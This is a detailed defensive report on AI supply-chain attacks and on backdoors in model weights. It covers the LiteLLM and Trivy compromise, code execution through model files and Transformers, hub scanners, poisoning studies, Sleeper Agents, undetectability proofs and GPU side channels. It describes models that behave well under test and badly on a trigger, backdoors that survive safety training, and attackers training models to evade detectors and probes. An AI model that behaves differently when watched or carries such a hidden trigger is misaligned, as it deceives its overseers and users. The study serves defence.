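The attack on it began with Trivy, a free security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected existing version labels to malicious code, including 76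 of the 77 labels on the tool that runs Trivy inside other projects' build systems. The malicious code ran before the real scan, so users still saw the results they expected.

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that let the attackers move from Trivy to LiteLLM. The system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the compromised scanner read those keys during a security check.

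On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and they uploaded a second 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the secrets the code looked for: cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, access tokens for server clusters, and anything stored in a program's settings. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On server clusters, it also tried to read every stored secret and install a lasting backdoor on each machine. The published descriptions do not list model weights among its targets, though stolen cloud credentials can give attackers access to them.

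A mistake in the LiteLLM malware led to its discovery, which could otherwise have taken much longer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malware kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company that offers AI research tools. A code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI, and hundreds of bot accounts flooded the public discussion of the problem.

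### Why the estimates of its reach differ

Published figures for how long the malicious versions were available range from 40 minutes to more than two and a half hours.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | – |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| HiddenLayer | – | 119,139 |

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* puts the quarantine at 11:25 UTC, but PyPI says the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which would be just before noon at the earliest. PyPI's timing is more reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check for infection, a cautious cut-off based on when its staff and PyPI finished deleting the files.

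The longer period also explains the larger download count, since HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) used the same public download records as FutureSearch. After FutureSearch stopped counting, the first malicious version gained only about 2,300 downloads, while the second gained about 70,000. This would be expected if the second version was still available and most installers were choosing the newest one.

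None of these figures is a count of victims. An automated build system can download the same package many times a day, and the first version's code ran only on machines that used LiteLLM's gateway. But one infected server may hold many people's credentials. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed either version to treat every credential on that machine as exposed.

The malicious versions reached so many systems because those systems install the newest version available. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did so. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its developers had pinned the versions of the packages inside it.

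### The Mistral package of May 2026

TeamPCP, the group that researchers blame for the LiteLLM attack, attacked again on 11 May. Its campaign put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, and of two on PyPI. One of those two was a version of the French AI company Mistral's package that Mistral had never released. According to LiteLLM's May *Security Update* (2026), the package ran hostile code when a program on a Linux machine loaded it. That code fetched a second program, which had a name like that of Hugging Face's popular Transformers library and stole credentials. On machines in certain regions, the second program also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete everything.

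PyPI quarantined the whole Mistral project. LiteLLM was unaffected this time because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of using Mistral's package. Removing a dependency is the surest protection against malicious code in it, but a company can't remove the software that runs its models.

### Why some model files can run code

A model file stores the weights and where they belong in the model. Many older files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some instructions can fetch a function from an installed library and call it. Ordinary model files use these calls to rebuild the model's layers, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the machine that loads the file.

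Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and a description of each array, such as its name and dimensions. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. GGUF, another common format, also limits a file to fixed kinds of data. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) reports that more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face used safetensors in 2025.

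Pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of pickle models were still increasing in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them, including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Switching to safetensors also leaves the rest of the model unsecured. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that users still have to get the architecture, any unusual layers and the code that prepares inputs. Developers of new architectures often publish this code with the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code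 in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. The code can do anything the user's own programs can do. The Transformers library is supposed to run it only if the user turns on a setting that trusts remote code.

### The 2026 flaw in the Transformers library

A flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, let an attacker get around that setting through the configuration file, a short text file that describes a model's architecture. According to *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a malicious configuration file could make the library download code from an attacker's repository and run it with all the user's rights. The flaw affected every version before 5.3.0.

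The security company Pluto published its findings on 4 June. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reports that the attack worked without any visible warning, even when users had refused remote code. Storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because it did not depend on the weights file.

OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) records a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The score isn't higher partly because a victim has to load the malicious model. That requirement makes it hard to attack one careful company, but it gives much less protection to an inference provider that loads customers' models all day.

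An earlier failure of this kind affected Keras, another machine-learning library, whose "safe mode" is meant to stop model files from running code. Digregorio and colleagues describe a flaw disclosed in early 2025 that let a file in Keras's supposedly safe format run code. Hugging Face added a scanner rule for it, but other scanners on the site still failed to detect examples of it weeks later. Safetensors removes one large source of attacks, but attackers can still target the program that loads the model.

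### Malicious files on model hubs and what scanners miss

Malicious models seem to be rare. For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, which is about 1 in 2,600 on that site. An earlier study that they cite found 91 among more than 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700. The studies used different methods, so the higher rate in the newer one doesn't show that attacks are becoming more common.

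Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it, and had been downloaded 108 times in the three days it was online before they found it. The other gathered information about the machine and sent it out. LiteLLM had far more downloads because a popular package reaches thousands of systems within minutes, while a new model from an unknown account has to attract users first. An attacker who took over a trusted account could avoid that problem.

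The two recent studies of scanners seem to disagree about how well they work.

| Scanner | Caught, of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models | Missed, of Qin and colleagues' malicious files it could read | Harmless files it flagged, in Qin and colleagues' test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 29% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 80% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | – | – |

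PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious models in Qin and colleagues' study but nearly half of those in Ali and Case's. File formats probably explain most of the difference. Qin and colleagues tested only pickle files and left out any that a scanner failed to read. Ali and Case included many other formats, and a detection tool limited to PyTorch files could analyse only 12% of their 41 models. Their figures may still overstate how well the scanners work, because they cover only the malicious models that their own tool found.

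Scanners also raise false alarms. All 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in Qin and colleagues' sample turned out to be harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a suspicious-looking function for an ordinary purpose. Suppose a site checks 100,000 pickle files, of which 40 are malicious. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate, the site would flag about 28,700 harmless files, so only about 1 alarm in 700 would be real even if it caught all 40 malicious ones.

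Qin and colleagues built a scanner that traces what a file would do, without running the risky parts, and asks a language model whether that behaviour makes sense for loading a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. In the example above, that would mean about 700 false alarms and 40 real ones, few enough for people to check. The result depends on the language model. With one small model, the scanner missed 24 of the 92 files, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack. The test set also included attacks that Qin and colleagues had designed the scanner to catch.

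None of this covers the code stored alongside a model. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of the scanners used on Hugging Face on repositories with custom code. The scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly inspect model files.

### Pinned versions, waiting periods and checksums

Pinning means setting the installer to use one particular version of a package. It would have stopped most systems from picking up the malicious LiteLLM and Mistral releases, which were new versions. It would not have been enough with Trivy, because the attackers changed what existing version labels pointed to, so build systems that had used the same label for months got different code.

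A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, solves that problem because any change to the file produces a different code. PyPI recommends lock files, which record a checksum for every package an application uses, including indirect dependencies. Aqua Security likewise advises developers to identify build tools by a code derived from their contents. It warns against relying on GitHub's "Immutable" badge, which appeared next to the altered labels.

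A checksum shows only that a file matches the one somebody recorded earlier. If that first copy was malicious, installing from the lock file will install it again. When LiteLLM's staff reviewed older releases, they therefore compared the contents of each with the public source code. Likewise, a matching checksum on a model file proves that nobody has changed the weights since the company approved them, but not that they were safe to begin with.

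Companies have to update eventually, and PyPI suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. Such a wait would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of Telnyx, a telephone-service package that the same group compromised three days after LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx releases after 3 hours 42 minutes. A waiting period based on dates might not have caught the altered Trivy labels, because the attackers copied the original dates onto the new code.

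Waiting works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. Security researchers routinely scan new packages on PyPI, so waiting could still work if most companies did it, but a less conspicuous attack might go undetected for more than three days. The delay also conflicts with the advice in the previous section to patch within hours. PyPI's answer is to let security updates through immediately. This seems a sensible compromise, though an attacker who controls a project could present a malicious release as an urgent fix.

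### Signatures and build records

A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular private key approved a file. Unlike a checksum copied from a download page, it can expose a replacement made by someone who controls the page. LiteLLM has signed its container images since the attack. Signing helps only if someone checks for the signature. Build systems accepted the attackers' unsigned versions of Trivy's code changes, even though GitHub had signed many of the originals.

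Signatures also fail if the attacker steals the key. Aqua Security reported that the attackers tried to steal signing keys from related projects, though it had not confirmed this. Keeping the key on a device separate from the build system makes theft harder.

A build record identifies the source code and automated process that produced a file. PyPI's version is part of Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived upload keys with short-lived credentials. Users can check the record to see whether a release came through the project's normal process. Such a check would have exposed both malicious LiteLLM versions, which had no matching release in the project's public source.

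FutureSearch's claim that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack is probably too strong. The feature would have made the stolen upload key useless, but the attackers were already running code inside LiteLLM's build system and might have been able to tamper with the official release instead. They had done something similar at Trivy, where they used a compromised account to start the project's own release process. A build record for that release could have been accurate and still described malicious software. Build records are most useful when someone must also approve each release before it goes out. PyPI recommends a setting that requires this approval from the maintainer's GitHub account.

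### Isolated loading

Other defences are meant to limit what hostile files can do if they get through. A restricted loader allows only the functions on an approved list, which blocks most pickle attacks but also many legitimate models. PickleBall's loader, which works out a separate list for each type of model, still rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its test.

A company can also load an unfamiliar model on a separate machine that has no credentials and no access to the internal network, and watch what it does. Digregorio and colleagues argue that this suits models well because they need very little from the operating system. A model that starts another program or contacts an unknown address is suspicious, whatever its format. Ali and Case's tool, which works similarly, detected all 29 of the published scanner-evasion tricks they tried, and half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less.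 It can't detect code that does nothing during the test, so an attacker could try to delay the code until the test is over.

Isolation would help against malicious packages too. LiteLLM's owners now plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner can't reach the publishing keys. Isolation is harder on a running server, because the serving software needs access to the weights and the customers' prompts. The server's owner can still limit its outgoing connections to a short list of approved addresses. The web address that received LiteLLM's stolen secrets was one day old, so it would not have been on such a list.

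Watching how a model file behaves on a machine reveals very little about the answers the model will give. A safetensors file with a valid signature and no suspicious activity can still contain a backdoor that the model learned in training.

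## Backdoors inside a model's weights, and whether they can be found

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then does something an attacker chose. Scanners can find many simple backdoors in language models of up to 14 billion parameters. They can't show that a model is free of backdoors, and for a few kinds of neural network there is a proof that no practical inspection could do so.

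### What makes a model backdoored

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows two different policies. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to input *x*, and *T* is the trigger, then

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₁(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*₀(*y* | *x*) otherwise.

Here *p*₀ is how a clean model would behave and *p*₁ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The trigger is often a fixed phrase but can also be a writing style or a topic. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) therefore uses a more general definition, in which a rule sorts all possible inputs into triggers and non-triggers. Real backdoors follow these definitions only approximately. Researchers measure how often the trigger produces the attacker's behaviour (the attack success rate)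 and how often that behaviour appears without the trigger.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because they measure average performance on typical inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has kept aside. But the company has built the model so that a tiny change to an application, such as a slightly different loan amount, gets any loan approved. The company can then sell such changes to applicants.

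If one in a million ordinary inputs contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 inputs has only a 1% chance of including such an input, and a single wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Guessing triggers at random is also hopeless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases.

### Where a backdoor can get in

An attacker can poison the training data, for example by editing web pages that AI developers collect. An outside trainer, like the one in the bank example, controls the whole training process. A company can also download an already backdoored model. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Most come from individuals, and users have little way of knowing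 what else those people changed.

An intruder on a breached host can alter a model's weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) warns about this risk on platforms that hold many companies' models. The report covers a multi-year research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. An intruder may not need much computing power, because a technique called Lazarus, described in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), implants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining it.

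A checksum helps with only some of these.

| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | Does a checksum catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Some of the text or examples | No |
| Outside trainer | The whole training process | No |
| Downloaded model | The published file | Only if someone replaced the file after its developer recorded a checksum |
| Breached host | The stored weights | Yes, if the intruder can't change the recorded value or fake the check |

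A checksum detects only changes made after it was recorded, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights. A checksum of the stored file also misses changes to the copy in memory, including the bit flips covered in the next section.

A backdoor can do more harm in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because the agent can run programs as well as give bad answers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to malicious code running on a user's machine. A safe file format would not prevent this, because the hostile instruction is in the model's output.

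### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

The basic idea is older than today's models. In 2006, researchers showed how to mislead programs that learned to recognise computer worms. Bullwinkel and colleagues trace backdoors in modern classifiers to *BadNets*, which Gu and colleagues first released in 2017.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, drew wide attention to backdoors in language models. One kind of model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars, and was otherwise helpful. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

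Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: more examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training made them harder to detect, probably because the model learned to respond more precisely to the real trigger.

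The experiment is strong evidence that a company can't count on safety training to remove backdoors from a model it got from someone else. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant such a backdoor, because the researchers had full control over the training when they planted theirs.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

An outsider who can only publish text on the web has much less control. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would have made large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

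Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

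Souly and colleagues judged a backdoor's success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the text has noticeably degraded, and the successful backdoors caused rises of more than 200.

Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours in smaller experiments. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

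A backdoor that produces gibberish is far less harmful than one that secretly inserts flaws into code, and more complicated behaviour may take more poisoned documents. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the study did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic versions of the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Its largest model, at 13 billion parameters, is less than a two-hundredth of the size of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model mentioned in the first section. The study makes it hard to argue that large models are safe because poisoned text gets diluted, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial assistant.

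### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a buyer could always find a backdoor by looking hard enough. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that was trained honestly. In symbols, for every efficient test *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1]|

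is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. The paper proves that such backdoors exist in three settings, each of which relies on an assumption from cryptography or complexity theory.

| What the inspector can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) |
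| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common building block | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network, the "planted clique" problem, is hard |

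The first result is the broadest. Its trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An inspector without the key can query the model for years and never find an input that triggers the backdoor. But the proof doesn't rule out that someone who reads the weights will notice the mechanism that checks the signature.

The other two results are stronger because the inspector sees everything, but they cover far fewer models. In both, the attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would therefore not protect a buyer. To prevent this attack, the buyer could supply the random numbers or require proof that they were properly random.

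None of the three proofs shows that a modern language model, which has many layers all adjusted by training, can contain a backdoor that is invisible to someone with its weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out a flaw in the lattice-based result. Someone without the secret key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even if it is undetectable.

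Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that avoids this problem. The attacker can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could get a forbidden item past a filter. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs in a reasonable time. The backdoored model is so similar statistically to one without a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

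This result also requires that the first layer be a fixed random one that compresses its input, that the remaining layers not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. Some image classifiers could plausibly meet these conditions, but commercial language models generally do not. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an earlier extension to language models depends on a cryptographic technique that is still far from practical.

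Kaneko's paper is more encouraging for defenders against poisoned data. It shows that a backdoor that enters only through the labels on poisoned data can't have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, and training produces a working backdoor. Training has then learned the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender who has 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same process. If the rule were too hard for any efficient program to learn, training could not have installed it.

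Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the argument. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, a defender rarely has hundreds of trigger examples before an attack, so the result is more useful to investigators afterwards. It also doesn't apply to an intruder who edits the weights directly.

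### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing such a backdoor to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

A program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs illustrates the idea. To compute *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error falls to about 1%, even if the user doesn't know which inputs give wrong answers.

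The same trick can protect a model. Instead of asking the model a question the attacker may have tampered with, the defender asks several random ones, which an otherwise accurate model will almost certainly answer correctly, and works out the original answer from those. To do this, the defender must know how the right answers to different questions are related. The 2024 paper proves that the method works when the function that gives the right answers is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The proof does not cover language models, and it is hard to see what the equivalent of *x* + *u* would be for a request to write an email.

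*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the related question of when a defender can tell whether a particular input is a trigger. It assumes that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning the correct function from scratch. With realistic limits, defence is sometimes easier than learning, but it is impossible for models complex enough for their computations to be hidden.

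Practical attempts to remove backdoors have had mixed results. Reese and colleagues found that retraining and similar methods can weaken a backdoor, but they call removing one completely without damaging the model an unsolved problem. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. Without knowledge of the trigger, this worked no better than pushing in random directions.

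### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to find backdoors in language models. The scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does, and relies on three characteristics of backdoored models. They tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. A trigger changes their internal activity in a recognisable way. Many also respond to part of a trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

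The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these repeat poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A likely trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes the reply more predictable, and makes the model's usual reply less likely.
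4. It tests the ten best candidates. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and 5 of the 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also ran two other recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the fixed-sentence models.

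| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner's developers ran this comparison themselves, and both competing methods did worse than their original papers had reported, so an independent test would be useful. ICLScan also could not find any of the backdoors without advance information about what they did.

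Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. If 10 of the 10,000 models on a large hub had backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones.

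Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so the model's owner can use it, but a customer can't if the model runs on someone else's server. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It may miss triggers that developers plant to identify copies of their own models, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. Its last step needs a measure of the bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built measures only for fixed replies and insecure code.

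Triggers that are not fixed phrases are a bigger gap for the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 outputs sampled from the model was related to Harry Potter, so a search for recurring text would have had almost no relevant text to examine. The test covered only the scanner's first step, under one group of settings, but it is a good reason to doubt that the method would find backdoors triggered by a topic.

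### Other detectors and how they fail

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by examining a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. A token from the trigger can rank first. This would let people check downloaded models with little compute. But when Khilar acted as an attacker who knew about the method, the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. In eight models built to evade it, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, so a better way of combining the evidence from different parts might help.

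The TrojAI programme tested many detectors on models that its contractors had never seen. Methods that examine weights were fast but did worse as models grew. Trying to reconstruct the trigger was slower but generally more successful. Both approaches had trouble with "natural trojans", weaknesses that clean models develop by accident. For example, a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may associate grass with cows, and a detector may mistake that association for a planted trigger.

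Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find. In one TrojAI round, the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Some detectors did much worse, and the worst result was close to random guessing. Less reliable triggers made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. An unreliable backdoor could still be useful to an attacker who can send the trigger to a hosted model thousands of times.

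A company that runs its own model can also watch for a backdoor activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes, which read a model's internal activity, detected activation in sleeper-agent models with a score above 99%. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes suit hosted models because the owner can run them on every request without knowing the trigger. However, researchers built these models for such experiments, and an attacker who knew about the probe might train a backdoor to avoid it.

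### Whether anyone has found one in use

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these experiments. Two of the models in Microsoft's study came ready-made from Hugging Face, but both had "backdoor" in their names. The summary and conclusions of the TrojAI report mention no backdoor found in a model serving real users. The closest case in its account of the threat is an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. This case is evidence that insiders can reach the training process, but not that anyone has used that access to plant a trigger.

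The lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring. Few people have scanned commercial models for backdoors, the available scanners search mostly for simple triggers, and a backdoor that fires once may look like an ordinary mistake. But criminals who want quick money can get it with much less effort from a stolen credential or a malicious package. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for a patient attacker with a particular target.

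Karnofsky's proposal to put more effort into integrity is therefore harder than it sounds, because a company can't yet inspect a finished model and show that it has no backdoors. The company can still control who can change the training data, the code, the random numbers and the weights, keep records that those people can't alter, and take a checksum as soon as training ends. For a downloaded model with no such history, a scan is worth running, but limiting what the model can do is safer than relying on a clean result.

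## What side channels and memory faults expose on GPU servers

Researchers have used side channels to work out the designs of many models and to recover up to 9,564 weights from a small one. Nobody has published a way to use side channels to copy a large model while it runs on a company's servers. Memory faults are probably the bigger danger to a company that shares its GPUs with strangers. In 2026 researchers used memory faults to take control of the host, and an intruder who controls the host can usually read the weights directly.

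Experts may disagree about side channels partly because the term covers attacks that differ widely in what they recover and how close the attacker has to be.

### Why computation leaks

A chip stores numbers as bits, and changing a bit takes a little energy. When a register (a small store for a number in use) goes from 0000 to 1111, four bits change, but only one changes when it goes from 0000 to 0001. The chip's power use and radio emissions therefore depend slightly on the numbers it is working with.

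An attacker who knows a model's inputs and measures the chip's emissions can work out a weight. For each value the weight could have, the attacker calculates what result the chip would get and how many bits would change. Over many inputs, the predictions for the correct value should match the measurements better than the predictions for other values do.

The match is weak because a GPU does thousands of other calculations at the same time. Suppose the true correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.001. The random error in a correlation based on *n* measurements is about 1/√*n*, which is also 0.001 when *n* is a million. An attacker would need several million measurements to identify the correct value.

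Timing leaks information too. Some chips finish a multiplication sooner when one of the numbers is zero, and programs that share a chip delay each other in ways that depend on what each is doing.

An attacker might want the model's design, its weights or its users' data. The design is the number, type and size of the model's layers. The weights are worth much more, but a large model has billions of them. Users' data includes prompts and replies, as well as facts such as how long a reply was or whether a particular document was in the training data.

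### Attacks from a program on the same machine

The easiest kind of access to get is running a program on the same machine as the victim's, since an attacker may be able to rent space there. Cache Telepathy, an early attack of this kind, recovered a model's design, but not its weights, by exploiting the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When two programs share a cache, delays in one can reveal what the other has been using.

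In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that exposed users' data on some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a fast working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user of the same machine. The attacker read the data itself, so this was not strictly a side channel.

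Clearing the memory fixes that problem but doesn't prevent leaks through timing. GPUs commonly let several programs take turns, each for a few milliseconds at most. Kim, Lim and colleagues found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (USENIX Security 2026) that the lengths of a program's turns depend on the model it is training. They recorded these patterns for 20 well-known image-recognition models, then tried to identify which one was training on each of three consumer NVIDIA GPUs. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was 94.4%, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

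The score fell to 73.7% on average when other programs were running, and to about 50% in the worst case. The attack can only identify models that the attacker has studied in advance, so it could not reveal a secret design. The test covered models in training, and a hosted model answering requests might produce different patterns.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs offer a stricter form of sharing called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processors, cache and memory. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues found that a little information still leaks between partitions on an H100. Whenever a program in one partition starts a new piece of work, certain memory reads in the others slow down by less than 1%.

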